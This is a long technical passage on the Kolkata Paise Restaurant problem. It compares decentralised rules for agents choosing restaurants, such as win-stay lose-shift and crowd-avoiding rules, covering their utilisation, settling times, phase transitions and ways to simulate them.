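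When all restaurants are equally good, an agent who has found a place has no reason to leave it. Under the win-stay, lose-shift rule, an agent who ate returns to the same restaurant every evening, and an agent who went hungry picks at random among yesterday's vacancies. Chakrabarti and colleagues mention this rule only in a remark, but it guarantees that everyone eats within N evenings. Hungry agents never visit a restaurant that already has a regular customer, so nobody who has eaten goes hungry again. There are always as many hungry agents as vacancies, and at least one more agent finds a place every evening until everyone has one.

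In practice it is much faster. If k agents went hungry yesterday, k restaurants were vacant. Each of those restaurants stays vacant tonight with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is a little under 1/e, so on average slightly fewer than k/e remain vacant. With 1,000 agents, the number who go hungry falls over successive evenings to about 368, 135, 50, 18, 7, 2 and then 1. With N agents, about N/e^τ go hungry on evening τ. This number reaches 1 after about ln N evenings, or 6.9 when N = 1,000.

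The average number of evenings until everyone eats, counting the first, can also be found exactly. One agent facing one vacancy needs one evening. Two agents facing two vacancies choose different restaurants half the time, and otherwise one of them has to wait until the next evening, so they need 1 + ½ evenings on average. Three need 1 + ½ + ⅓, and in general N agents need 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58. This comes to 2.9 evenings for ten agents, 7.5 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million. In a large game, an agent misses an average of about 0.58 dinners in total, whereas under random choice it misses 0.37 every evening.

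For variants without an exact answer, a theorem by Rego, quoted in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), gives an upper bound on the average time to place every agent. If the expected number of unplaced agents always falls to less than 1/β of its current value each evening, the average time is less than ⌈log_β N⌉ + β/(β − 1) evenings. With β = e and N = 1,000, the bound is 8.6 evenings, slightly above the true average of 7.5.

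The rule depends on the list of vacancies. Chakrabarti and Ghosh also studied clients who cannot see which servers stood idle. These clients search among all servers until one accepts them, then return to it every time after that. A searcher sometimes wins the draw at a server that already has a regular client. Both then keep returning there, though only one can succeed each time, and some other server stays idle permanently.

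| Evening | f, random choice | f, return for good, search everywhere | f, return for good, search yesterday's vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Long run | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1 |

Biswas and colleagues suggest that 0.80 may be the most that agents with one evening's memory can reach in a short time, even as N goes to infinity. This limit can hold only for agents who don't see the vacancies, because win-stay, lose-shift also needs one evening's memory and reaches 0.95 on the third evening for any N.

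A hungry agent also gains nothing that evening by breaking the rule and going to a restaurant that another agent is returning to. Its chance of eating there is 50%, against at least 63% at a vacant restaurant. This depends on the restaurants being equally good and on there being a place for everyone. If the restaurants are ranked, agents who end up at a poor one have a reason to leave. If λ is above 1, the restaurants fill up sooner, but agents who are still searching when the last vacancy is filled never eat as long as the others keep returning. Utilisation would then be perfect, but meals would be divided about as unequally as possible.

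### The same task under another name

Computer scientists and economists had worked on this task before the Kolkata game existed. In *Dispersion Games* (2002), Grenager, Powers and Shoham extended anti-coordination games to any number of agents and actions. The agents prefer to be spread as widely as possible over the actions. With N agents and N actions, the best outcomes are the N! arrangements with one agent per action. Their examples include balancing the load between computers and dividing roles within a team of robots. They compared standard learning rules from game theory and artificial intelligence with rules designed to disperse agents.

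In *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, Alpern and Reyniers (2002) asked how quickly agents who see every crowd size but cannot talk can reach separate locations. In their basic rule, an agent who is alone stays put. Every other agent chooses at random among the locations that do not have exactly one agent, including its current one.

This rule suits the all-fail version of the game, in which nobody in a crowd wins. If k agents are not yet alone, they choose among k locations, and about k/e of them end up alone the next evening. The other 63% must try again, compared with 37% under win-stay, lose-shift with the one-served rule. A thousand agents therefore need about 15 evenings instead of 7.5, because no random draw gives one member of each crowd a claim to the place.

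Perfect coordination has been available since at least 2002 when agents have a public record of crowds, though Polenakis and colleagues, who use the all-fail rule, write that it "remains elusive" for learning agents.

Alpern and Reyniers also prove that their rule is an equilibrium, even among selfish agents who care only about how many others share their location. If r agents are searching, one who follows the rule expects to share its location with (r − 1)/r others, fewer than the one it would certainly have if it joined an agent who is alone.

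Their rule is not always the fastest. Suppose five agents are at five locations in crowds of 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. If all five choose at random among the five locations, the chance that they all end up at different locations is about one in 26. Alpern and Reyniers have the three agents from the larger crowd choose among the three vacancies, while the other two choose between the two occupied locations. This raises the chance to one in nine. All five agents see the same public record, but each also knows its own position, so the two groups can choose from different locations.

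### When the record is incomplete or wrong

A full record may not be available, so it matters how much of it the agents need. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2017), in *Emergence of Distributed Coordination in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, simulated 1,000 agents, each of whom starts with the same probability for every restaurant and revises its probabilities after going hungry. They gave the agents different kinds of record:

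- Each agent knows where a certain number of particular other agents went, and avoids those restaurants.
- The agents form groups, and the members of a group share this information with one another.
- Each agent knows which restaurants in one block had customers, and moves its probability to the others in that block.
- All agents receive a list of vacancies, which may be inaccurate, or which they may only partly believe, or both.

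Each rule had two versions. In the first, an agent who has eaten somewhere returns there for good, even if it later goes hungry, while in the second it searches again whenever it goes hungry. With the first version, utilisation after 20 evenings was about 0.8 when agents had no information and 1 when they had complete information about other agents or restaurants. The second version did better under every rule. When agents knew about 5% of the other agents or 5% of the restaurants, utilisation came close to 1 within a few evenings.

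Much of the gain behind the 5% figure comes from searching again after a failure. Suppose the agents have no record, those who ate return, and those who went hungry search among all N restaurants. A restaurant that has had a customer then always has one, because whoever ate there comes back. If a fraction u of the agents went hungry yesterday, about ue^(−u) go hungry tonight. Repeating this calculation gives a utilisation of about 0.96 after 20 evenings and 0.99 after 100. A partial record mainly speeds up the end of the process, when a few agents have to find the few vacancies left among a thousand restaurants.

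Wrong information lowers utilisation more than missing information does. When agents fully trusted a list of vacancies that was only 5% accurate, utilisation could end up well below 1, even if they searched again after every failure. Agents who fully trust the list never choose restaurants missing from it, and many of the real vacancies are among those. Utilisation still came close to 1 when agents had an accurate list but only 5% belief in it. When Ghosh and Chakrabarti varied accuracy and belief together, stronger belief in a poor list did not steadily raise utilisation, and accuracy had little effect when agents mostly disregarded the list. Weak trust therefore seems safer when the list's accuracy is unknown.

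Two of the printed formulas for these rules need correcting. An agent who rules out restaurants with combined probability P should divide each remaining probability by 1 − P, because the printed update makes the probabilities sum to less than 1. The formula for a list of accuracy α swaps α and 1 − α. A vacant restaurant should appear on the list with probability α + (1 − α)/e, and an occupied one with probability (1 − α)/e.

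## Choosing a rule when each agent sees only its own restaurant

With a public list of the previous day's vacancies, a thousand agents can fill every restaurant in about a week. Without the list, each agent knows only how many people came to his own restaurant and whether he ate. Rules that use just this information still do much better than random choice within ten evenings, although filling the last restaurant can take years.

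### The crowd-avoiding rule

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Ghosh and colleagues. An agent who was in a crowd of n returns to the same restaurant the next evening with probability 1/n, whether or not they ate, and otherwise picks one of the other N − 1 restaurants at random. An agent who was alone therefore always returns.

On average, one member of each crowd returns, whatever the crowd's size. If fN restaurants had customers, about fN agents return and (1 − f)N move, so about as many agents move as there are vacant restaurants. But the moving agents don't know which restaurants are vacant, and most of them end up at one that already has a customer.

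Ghosh and colleagues found a utilisation of about 0.8, and later simulations agree. Sinha and Chakrabarti (2019) measured 0.795 in *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, and their agents reached it in about five evenings. Biswas and colleagues ran the rule with between 100 and 51,200 agents and found that utilisation settled at about 0.80 at every size, in about eight evenings.

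The literature uses "crowd avoiding" for two different rules. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) uses it for the strict rule that fills only 46% of restaurants, and calls the rule described here "stochastic crowd avoiding". Biswas and colleagues call the rule described here "crowd avoiding".

### Where the 80% comes from

Ghosh and colleagues explain the figure with a calculation. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the fractions of restaurants with zero, one and two visitors, and assume that no restaurant has more than two.

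1. The fractions cover all restaurants, so a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 1.
2. There are as many agents as restaurants, so a₁ + 2a₂ = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a₀ = a₂, which means that there is one vacancy for every crowd of two.
3. Each agent in a crowd of two leaves with probability ½, so on average one agent leaves each such restaurant, and a₂N agents move in total. They spread evenly over the restaurants, so they fill a fraction a₂ of the vacancies, or a₀a₂ of all restaurants.
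4. Both agents in a crowd of two leave with probability ¼. This empties a₂/4 of all restaurants, but moving agents refill a fraction a₂ of these on the same evening, which leaves a₂/4 − a₂²/4 newly vacant.
5. In the long run, as many vacancies appear as disappear, so a₀a₂ = a₂/4 − a₂²/4. Dividing by a₂ and using a₀ = a₂ gives a₀ = (1 − a₀)/4, so a₀ = 0.2.

Hence a₂ = 0.2, a₁ = 0.6 and f = a₁ + a₂ = 0.8. As the fourth step shows, the rule is limited because two agents who meet cannot agree on who should stay. A quarter of the time they both leave, giving up a meal that one of them could have had.

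The calculation ignores crowds of three or more and the chance that two moving agents arrive at the same restaurant. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, no crowd size above two accounted for more than 3% of restaurants. For very large N, a calculation without these simplifications gives 20.4% of restaurants vacant, 61.7% with one agent, 15.8% with two and 2.2% with more. Utilisation is then 0.796, so the effects of the two simplifications almost cancel out.

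### Why the agents never settle

If every agent has a restaurant to itself, every agent returns to it and the arrangement lasts forever. In a large game, the crowd-avoiding rule almost never reaches this arrangement because small disturbances grow.

Suppose one restaurant has two agents, one is vacant, and every other restaurant has one agent. With probability ¼ neither agent in the pair leaves, and there is still one pair. With probability ½ one leaves and almost certainly joins a lone agent, so there is again one pair. With probability ¼ both leave and join different lone agents, which makes two pairs and a second vacancy. The average is 1.25 pairs, so the number of pairs grows on average by a quarter each evening until there are enough vacancies to absorb the moving agents.

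Spare restaurants can stop this growth. With λN agents, a moving agent joins a lone agent with probability only about λ, so one pair becomes ¼ + λ pairs on average. This average is below 1 only if λ is below ¾. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transitions in crowd dynamics of resource allocation*, simulated the rule with a million restaurants and found that the agents permanently stopped colliding only when λ was below 0.7502.

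*Dispersion processes* (Cooper, McDowell and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a rule under which each agent in a crowd leaves with the same probability, whatever the crowd's size. If that probability is ½, the threshold is also ¾. The number of evenings until everyone is alone grows as log N below the threshold and exponentially with N above it. The crowd-avoiding rule differs from this one only in crowds of three or more, which are rare near the perfect arrangement.

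The standard game, with λ = 1, is far above the threshold. A very small group can still reach the perfect arrangement by chance. For example, two agents who meet at one of two restaurants separate with probability ½ each evening, so they take two more evenings on average to do so.

### How fast it gets to 80%

Papers disagree about how the settling time depends on N. Ghosh and colleagues suggested that it grows at most like √N, Chakraborti and colleagues give log N, and Biswas and colleagues find no dependence at all. The last two can both be right, depending on what counts as settling. In a large game, the gap between f and its long-run value shrinks by about a quarter each evening, whatever N is. If settling means coming within, say, 0.02 of that value, it takes about eight evenings for any large N. If it means that the gap is too small to distinguish from random fluctuations, the time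 grows like log N, by about four evenings for each tenfold increase in N, because the fluctuations shrink as N grows.

### Whether an agent gains by ignoring the rule

The 80% depends on agents leaving restaurants when they would do better to return. Suppose everyone follows the crowd-avoiding rule in a large game. An agent from a crowd of two eats with probability 0.69 if it returns, since the other agent leaves half the time, and 0.57 if it moves. Even an agent from a very large crowd has a slightly better chance if it returns, 0.58.

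An agent who never moves therefore eats on about 83% of evenings, compared with 80% for agents who follow the rule. If every agent stayed put after the first evening, f would remain at 0.63. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues also note that waiting at a crowded restaurant can be rational, because an agent may expect the others to leave.

### The greedy version

When two agents choose the same restaurant under the crowd-avoiding rule, both may go elsewhere the next day, because the one who ate is as likely to leave as the one who didn't. Under the greedy crowd-avoiding rule of Biswas and colleagues, the agent who ate always returns, and the others in a crowd of n still each return with probability 1/n.

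Under this rule, once a restaurant has had a customer, it has one every evening afterward, though not always the same one, because a newcomer may win the draw. The number of empty restaurants can only fall, so f eventually reaches 1. Biswas and colleagues simulated up to 6,400 agents, with about 30 runs for each N, and report that this takes about eN evenings (e ≈ 2.72). For 1,600 agents, that is about 4,350 evenings, or twelve years.

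Most restaurants fill long before that. The table shows the average crowds each evening in a very large game. The last column uses the earlier rule for agents with no record, under which those who ate return and all the others move.

| Evening | Crowd-avoiding | Greedy crowd-avoiding | Greedy, and every hungry agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
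| 10 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The greedy rule leaves fewer restaurants vacant than the ordinary one from the second evening on. After the first few evenings, its fraction of vacant restaurants falls roughly as 2/t, where t is the number of evenings played, so vacancies fall by about half each time t doubles.

The rule in the last column is about twice as fast as the greedy one. If the agent who ate is certain to return, nobody else needs to keep the restaurant occupied, and a hungry agent who also returns only delays the search. The hungry agent's chance of eating there is at most ½, compared with nearly 1 at a vacant restaurant. Agents following this rule do not need to count the crowd, since each acts only on whether it ate.

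### How long the last vacancy takes

A simple estimate shows why the greedy rule needs a time proportional to N to finish. If k restaurants are still vacant, then k agents are surplus, and when k is small nearly all of them are in crowds of two. Each surplus agent moves with probability ½ and, if it moves, finds a vacancy with probability k/(N − 1). On average, the k agents fill about k²/(2N) vacancies per evening, so the next vacancy takes about 2N/k² evenings to fill.

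The last vacancy therefore takes about 2N evenings to fill, the one before it N/2, and the one before that 2N/9. The total is 2N(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = 2N × π²/6, or about 3.3N. For a thousand agents, that is about 3,300 evenings, or nine years, including more than five years to fill the last vacancy.

In *The Dispersion Time of Random Walks on Finite Graphs*, Rivera, Stauffer and colleagues (2018) prove this result for a nearly identical process. Their particles jump at random between n sites, and when any arrive at an empty site, one settles there permanently and the others keep moving. If every unsettled particle jumps at every step, the last one settles after (π²/6)n steps on average, or about 1.64n, matching the last column of the table. They also show that the time doubles if each unsettled particle pauses with probability ½ at each step, which gives 3.3n again. The greedy rule differs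 from the version with pauses only in crowds of three or more.

Biswas and colleagues give a heuristic argument for eN. Under random choice, a restaurant has exactly one visitor with probability 1/e, so it takes e evenings on average to get exactly one, and they multiply this by the N restaurants. But the agents do not keep choosing at random, and the restaurants do not fill one after another at a constant rate. The argument also leaves out the probability of returning, although the estimate above shows that the time would halve if hungry agents always moved.

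Their simulations agree with the estimate better than the difference between 2.7 and 3.3 suggests. The length of a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.1N, because so much depends on when one agent happens to find one restaurant. An average over 30 runs still has a standard error of about 0.4N, so the results at any one size cannot distinguish the two constants. Several sizes that all fit eN would be harder to attribute to chance. The estimate also implies that half of all runs finish within about 2.7N evenings, while a few very long ones raise the average to 3.3N, so eN describes a typical run well. For planning, it is enough to know that the time is a few times N.

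### Who goes hungry in the meantime

Biswas and colleagues tracked 50 individual agents that used the greedy rule. The agents' ranking by success rate changed many times, mostly during the first fifth of the run. One agent that failed on several of the first evenings still finished with a success rate of about 90%.

The reason is that hunger passes from one agent to another. Late in the game, a hungry agent usually shares a restaurant with one other agent the next evening, whether it returns or moves. It wins the draw half the time, and the other agent then goes hungry instead, so a spell without food lasts about two evenings on average.

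Biswas and colleagues report that in larger games the gap between the least successful agent and a perfect record shrinks slightly and then levels off. They give the limit as 9 to 13 percentage points in one passage and 8 to 11 in another. The limit should probably be much smaller. By the same estimate as before, a thousand agents miss about 13 dinners each over the roughly 3,300 evenings before the last vacancy fills. An agent who missed five times as many would still have eaten on 98% of evenings. The gap of up to 15 points among 50 agents is plausible, because those runs last only about 150 evenings and a few early failures lower an agent's success rate considerably.

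Under the ordinary crowd-avoiding rule, the average agent misses one dinner in five for as long as the game lasts. By the hundredth evening, the agent has missed about 20 dinners, more than the average agent misses under the greedy rule in the whole nine years.

### The conjectured limit

Ghosh and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether such rules have an upper limit on utilisation and how long agents would need to reach it. Biswas and colleagues propose a limit of 0.80, reached in about ten evenings. They also conjecture that agents who remember only yesterday's crowd at their own restaurant cannot reach f = 1 in a time that does not depend on N. They say they base this conjecture on simulations and have no theoretical argument for it.

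The claim about f = 1 is almost certainly right. Agents know nothing about restaurants that nobody has visited yet, so they can find them only by chance. Even if all N agents searched at random every evening, they would miss about 1/e of the remaining unvisited restaurants each time, so finding them all takes at least about ln N evenings.

But this test is very strict, since win-stay, lose-shift fails it even with a full list of vacancies, taking about ln N evenings. The larger difference is between ln N evenings with the list and a multiple of N without it. As long as agents who have eaten stay where they are, the last hungry agent must find the one vacancy among N − 1 restaurants alone, and any other agent who joined the search would leave its own restaurant empty. A different rule might still finish sooner, and the simulations by Biswas and colleagues cover only two rules.

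The crowd-avoiding rule settles at a utilisation f of 0.80, but this is not a limit. The greedy rule passes it on the fifth evening and reaches 0.87 on the tenth. If hungry agents always move, f is 0.92 by the tenth evening. These values do not depend on N once N is large. Sinha and Chakrabarti also found that agents who are less ready to leave a crowd reach a higher utilisation but take longer to settle. Biswas and colleagues describe the settling time as independent of N.

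The conjecture goes wrong because it compares each rule's long-run utilisation with the time it takes to reach it. By that measure the greedy rule looks very slow, since its long-run utilisation is exactly 1 and the last few vacancies take thousands of evenings to fill. Someone choosing a rule for a system that will run for a month should compare the values of f on the tenth and thirtieth evenings. On those evenings the greedy rule is clearly better than the ordinary one, and sending every hungry agent elsewhere is better still.

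## Simulating a rule: steady states, settling times and phase transitions

A few dozen lines of code are enough to check the crowd-avoiding rule's utilisation of 0.80, or the greedy rule's 0.87 on the tenth evening. Interpreting the results is harder than writing the code, because they depend on when the run stops and on what the programmer counts as settled.

### A procedure

1. Send each of the N agents to a random restaurant.
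2. Count the crowd at every restaurant and store the counts. If the rule depends on who ate, draw one agent from each crowd.
3. Record f, the number of restaurants with two or more agents, and each agent's total of meals so far.
4. Work out every agent's next restaurant from the stored counts, and move the agents only when all of them have chosen.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every agent is alone or a fixed number of evenings has passed, and note which of these ended the run.
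6. Do it all again with new random numbers, and then at several values of N. Biswas and colleagues doubled N from each size to the next.

A program is most likely to go wrong at step 4. If it moves agents one at a time and updates the counts as it goes, then when one agent leaves a pair, the other is immediately alone and stays, so an occupied restaurant never empties. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues note that with this kind of updating the agents can stop moving at any λ up to 1, so the crowd-avoiding rule would seem to fill every restaurant instead of 80% of them.

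The starting state usually matters little. If all N agents start in one restaurant under the crowd-avoiding rule, about one of them returns and the rest scatter, so the next evening they are spread out much as if they had chosen at random. But if agents in a crowd return with a fixed probability of 0.95, a starting crowd of 1,000 takes about 135 evenings to disperse.

Besides the test against random choice, a very small game makes a good check. In a game with three agents and three restaurants under the crowd-avoiding rule, suppose two agents are together and the third is alone. The next evening, all three are alone with probability 1/4, and all three choose the same restaurant with probability 1/16. On average, it takes 137/34, or about 4.03, more evenings until everyone is alone. A program that averages 3.5 or 5 over many thousands of runs has a mistake in it.

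### Deciding that a run has settled

Sinha and Chakrabarti count a run as settled when average utilisation stays within a preset margin over the next hundred evenings. This test works well for the crowd-avoiding rule, which reaches its plateau in a few evenings, but badly for a rule that improves slowly.

Vacancies under the greedy rule fall only as 2/t, so with a margin of 0.01 the rule passes the test for having settled on about evening 100, at f = 0.98. With a margin of 0.001, it passes on about evening 400, at f = 0.995. Neither is the settling time, because f keeps rising to 1. A graph of f is no more reliable than the test. With 1,000 agents, it looks flat at 0.999 for the years it takes to fill the last vacancy.

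Using too few runs can also mislead. Separating the two estimates of the greedy rule's settling time, 3.3N and eN, by three standard errors takes about 120 runs. Programmers also tend to limit the length of a run and average only the runs that finish, which makes the average too low because it leaves out the slowest runs. The median of all the runs avoids this problem as long as more than half of them finish.

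### Arrangements that last for ever

An absorbing state is an arrangement that a system can enter but never leave. Under the crowd-avoiding rule, every arrangement in which all agents are alone is absorbing. Such an arrangement can be reached from any other, so a finite game is certain to end in one eventually.

A simulation with a thousand agents cannot in practice run long enough to reach a perfect arrangement. On a typical evening, about 200 restaurants have two agents each and 200 have none. To reach a perfect arrangement the next evening, exactly one agent would have to leave each pair, and each of those 200 agents would have to choose a different vacant restaurant. The chance of this is about 10⁻²⁸⁵. A gradual decline in the number of pairs is more likely, but when few pairs are left their number tends to grow. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues conclude that large systems find these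 arrangements only on timescales far beyond any simulation.

The plateau at 0.80 is therefore not the final state, although a large game will not leave it in any practical run. To find out which kind of plateau a new rule has, one can run it with very few agents, say 5, 10, 15 and 20, and record how long they take to come to rest. If each step up in N multiplies the time by a similar factor, the time grows exponentially and large games will stay on the plateau. If the time grows only in proportion to N, large games can come to rest if the simulation runs for more evenings.

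### Making agents less ready to leave

Sinha and Chakrabarti studied two families of rules that make agents more or less patient:

- An agent from a crowd of n returns with probability n^(−α), and otherwise goes elsewhere at random. With α = 1 this is the crowd-avoiding rule.
- An agent who was alone always returns, and an agent from any larger crowd returns with a fixed probability p.

One equation in their paper treats p as the probability of moving, but their results make sense only if p is the probability of returning.

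If α = 0 or p = 1, nobody ever moves and f stays at its first-evening value of 63%. If α is slightly above 0 or p slightly below 1, f comes close to 1. Two agents at the same restaurant lose it only if both leave on the same evening, which happens with probability (1 − p)², while exactly one leaves to search with probability 2p(1 − p). As p approaches 1, losses become rare much faster than searches do, but searches also become rarer, so the settling time grows without limit.

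Sinha and Chakrabarti fitted power laws to both effects. The waste, 1 − f, falls in proportion to α^β or (1 − p)^β, and the settling time grows in proportion to α^(−γ) or (1 − p)^(−γ). The exponents β and γ were the same for both families, within error. Sinha and Chakrabarti also placed the restaurants on grids, where an agent who moves can go only to a neighbouring restaurant.

| Where a moving agent can go | β (waste) | γ (settling time) | Largest N | f at α = 1 | Settling time at α = 1 |
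|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other restaurant | 0.80 | 1.18 | 4,000 | 0.795 | 5 evenings |
| Six neighbours on a cubic grid | 0.87 | 1.11 | 64,000 | 0.814 | 6 evenings |
| Four neighbours on a square grid | 1.0 | 1.05 | about 19,600 | 0.844 | 12 evenings |

The fitted values of β have errors of 0.05, and those of γ 0.05 to 0.07. When agents can go anywhere, halving α cuts the waste by a factor of about 1.7 and lengthens the settling time by a factor of about 2.3. Biswas and colleagues later gave a simpler summary of the same study, in which waste equals α and settling time is proportional to 1/α.

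When agents nearly always abandon a crowd (p = 0.05), f settles within two to four evenings, but at low values of 0.69 if agents can go anywhere, 0.67 on the square grid and 0.63 on the cubic grid. The cubic grid result is no better than random choice.

On a line, where each restaurant has two neighbours, Sinha and Chakrabarti say that f reaches 1 for any α above 0 and any p below 1, so there is no transition. But in earlier simulations by Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues, with 10,000 restaurants on a line and λ = 1, the agents came to rest only if p was above about 0.43. A simple case supports this earlier result. If agents on a ring always move to the right and never return to a crowd, a pair moves to the next restaurant, joins the agent there, and the group continues round the ring until it includes everyone.

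### A rough check on the exponents

The calculation behind the crowd-avoiding rule's 0.80 extends to any return probability q. Let w be the fraction of vacant restaurants, and assume again that no crowd is larger than two. Now 2(1 − q)wN agents move each evening instead of wN, and both members of a pair leave with probability (1 − q)² instead of ¼. As many vacancies are filled as created when

2(1 − q)w² = (1 − q)²w[1 − 2(1 − q)w]

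Solving for w gives

w = (1 − q)/(2 + 2(1 − q)²)

At q = 1/2 the waste is 0.20, as before. Near q = 1 the denominator is close to 2, so the waste is about (1 − q)/2 and falls linearly as q approaches 1. The estimate therefore gives β = 1 when agents can go anywhere, whereas the fitted value is 0.80.

The formula is only an estimate, and it does poorly for impatient agents because larger crowds are then common. At q = 0.05 it gives a waste of 0.25, while the simulated value is 0.31. Close to q = 1, larger crowds are rare and the formula should be reliable. Part of the disagreement may come from the range of the fit. According to the formula, halving 1 − q from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the waste by a factor of only 1.7, an apparent exponent of about 0.77, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the waste by a factor of 1.98. A single straight line through points from both regions would have a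 slope in between.

The same balance suggests a larger disagreement about settling time. Near the long-run value and for q close to 1, the gap between f and its final value shrinks each evening by a fraction of about (1 − q)², so the settling time should grow as 1/(1 − q)², with an exponent of 2 rather than 1.18. The difference could come from using a fixed margin to decide when the waste has settled. The table shows how the estimate changes from the first evening, when 37% of restaurants are vacant, until the waste is within a given margin of its final value.

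| 1 − q | Final waste | 1/(1 − q)² | Evenings to come within 0.05 | Evenings to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 25 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 55 | 165 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 400 | 134 | 470 |
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 1,600 | 300 | 1,240 |

Each halving of 1 − q multiplies the third column by 4. In the column for a margin of 0.05, the last halving multiplies the time by about 2.25, close to the 2.27 that an exponent of 1.18 would give. So an exponent close to 1 may mean only that the margin was wide compared with the final waste. Repeating the experiment with the margin narrowed in proportion to the waste could settle this, but it would take more than 4,000 agents to keep random fluctuations from hiding the gap.

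### Fewer agents than restaurants

In a large game with λ = 1, agents who can go anywhere never come to rest at any p below 1. With spare restaurants they can, and the argument that gave the crowd-avoiding rule its threshold of ¾ works for any fixed p. If one pair remains and everyone else is alone, that pair becomes p² + 2(1 − p)λ pairs on average by the next evening, in place of the crowd-avoiding rule's ¼ + λ. This is below 1 if

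λ < (1 + p)/2

Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues found the same boundary in simulations with 100,000 restaurants. Below the critical ratio the system is in a frozen phase, in which collisions die out and everyone keeps a restaurant. Above it the system is in an active phase, in which some fraction of the restaurants is always crowded. Physicists call this change a phase transition. The crowded fraction grows continuously from zero as λ rises past the critical ratio, and the settling time diverges as λ approaches that ratio from either side.

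On a grid, agents can come to rest at higher values of λ.

| Critical ratio of agents to restaurants | Any restaurant | Square grid | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-avoiding rule | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Everyone leaves a crowd (p = 0) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Cooper and colleagues independently studied the p = 0 rule and found by experiment that the ratio is at least 0.89 on a ring.

Within the frozen phase, pairs disappear fastest when p = λ, which minimises their expected number, p² + 2(1 − p)λ. With λ = 0.6, agents who return with probability 0.6 cut the remaining pairs by 16% each evening, while agents who return with probability 0.3 or 0.9 cut them by only 7%. Ghosh, De Martino and colleagues call this a "faster-is-slower" effect, since agents who hurry away from a crowd can take longer to settle than agents who wait.

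Small simulations can be misleading near the critical ratio. In *Dispersion on the Complete Graph*, De Ambroggio, Makai and Panagiotou (2023) derived the settling time at p = 0 for (1 + ε)N/2 agents, where ε measures the distance from the threshold. Well below the threshold, the settling time is of order ln(ε²N)/|ε|. Within about √N agents of it, the settling time is of order √N. Above that range, it grows exponentially with ε²N. Seeing the active phase therefore requires a large ε²N, but at 5% above the threshold with 400 restaurants, ε²N is only 1. A system this small will often settle by luck, which may make the threshold seem higher than it is.

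At the threshold, settling times vary widely relative to their average, and adding runs or agents does not reduce this spread. *Limit Laws for Critical Dispersion on Complete Graphs* (De Ambroggio, Makai and colleagues, 2024) proves that the settling time divided by √N remains random as N grows. With exactly N/2 agents, this ratio averages about 2.1, so a million restaurants need about 2,100 evenings on average.

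### Settling times in minority games

The two-sided minority game can settle much faster than the restaurant game. In *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011) adapted the crowd-avoiding rule to 2M + 1 agents who learn the size of each side every evening. If the larger side has M + 1 + Δ agents, about Δ of them need to move, so each moves with probability about Δ/(M + 1 + Δ), while the agents on the smaller side stay.

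The number who move is then about Δ, give or take √Δ, so the excess shrinks to roughly its own square root every evening. With a million agents, it falls from about 500 to 22, then 5, then 2. The time needed grows very slowly, as log log N.

The result is an unfair absorbing state. Once the split is M to M + 1, the same M agents win every evening. Dhar and colleagues avoid this by having each agent switch sides with probability M^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1, whenever the agents reach this split. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, about 63 of the 2,001 agents switch, which creates an imbalance of around eight, and the sorting starts again.

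Agents do not need to know the excess exactly. In *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game* (2011), Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues let agents act on a guess of g times the true excess Δ. About gΔ agents then move, and the new excess is |g − 1|Δ, which shrinks when g is below 2. At g = 2 the excess switches sides without changing size. Above 2 it keeps switching sides and remains at M(g − 2)/g in size. The settling time grows as 1/(2 − g) as g approaches 2, so this is another transition between a frozen and an active phase. The threshold was the same when each agent made its own random guess and g was the average.

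Making the outcome fair by design takes far longer. Rajpal and Dhar (2018), in *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game*, study 2N + 1 agents who want a rotation in which each wins on exactly N of every 2N + 1 evenings. To keep the rotation, each agent needs a different number, which it has to work out from the attendance record alone.

The agents first reach an exact split of N and N + 1 in the fast way just described. The N agents on the smaller side all take the number 0, and the other N + 1 each need a different number. Each of these N + 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to switch sides, and the next day's attendance shows how many did. The smaller of the two new groups takes the lower numbers and the larger takes the rest. Each group then divides in the same way while everyone else stays put, until every group has one member. Assigning the numbers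 takes 2 evenings on average for two agents, 3⅓ for three, and about N/ln 2, or 1.44N, for N + 1. For 2,001 agents in total, that is about 1,440 evenings, or almost four years, while reaching the unfair split takes less than a week. Rajpal and Dhar have not proved that their method is the fastest.

A frozen arrangement need not be efficient. *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games* (Vemula and Biswas, 2025) simulates 101 locations with 21 to 151 agents per location. Each agent can use only two of the locations and wants to be at the less crowded one. The best of three rules had each agent compare the present crowd with the crowd it remembered from its last stay at the other location. Rules that used up-to-date information settled quickly but left the crowds more uneven, presumably because many agents rushed to the same quiet location at once.

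Under the memory-based rule, the time until all movement stopped grew roughly as the 1.2 power of the number of agents per location. At that point, some agents were still at the more crowded of their two locations. They had last seen the other one early in the run, when crowds were very uneven, and they stayed away because they remembered a crowd that had long since gone.

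## Ranked restaurants: taking turns, and whether agents will comply

The learning rules described so far work best when all restaurants are equally good. When all agents rank the restaurants in the same order, crowds form at the best ones. Even if the agents spread out, one of them gets the worst meal every evening and may not put up with it.

### Choosing by quality

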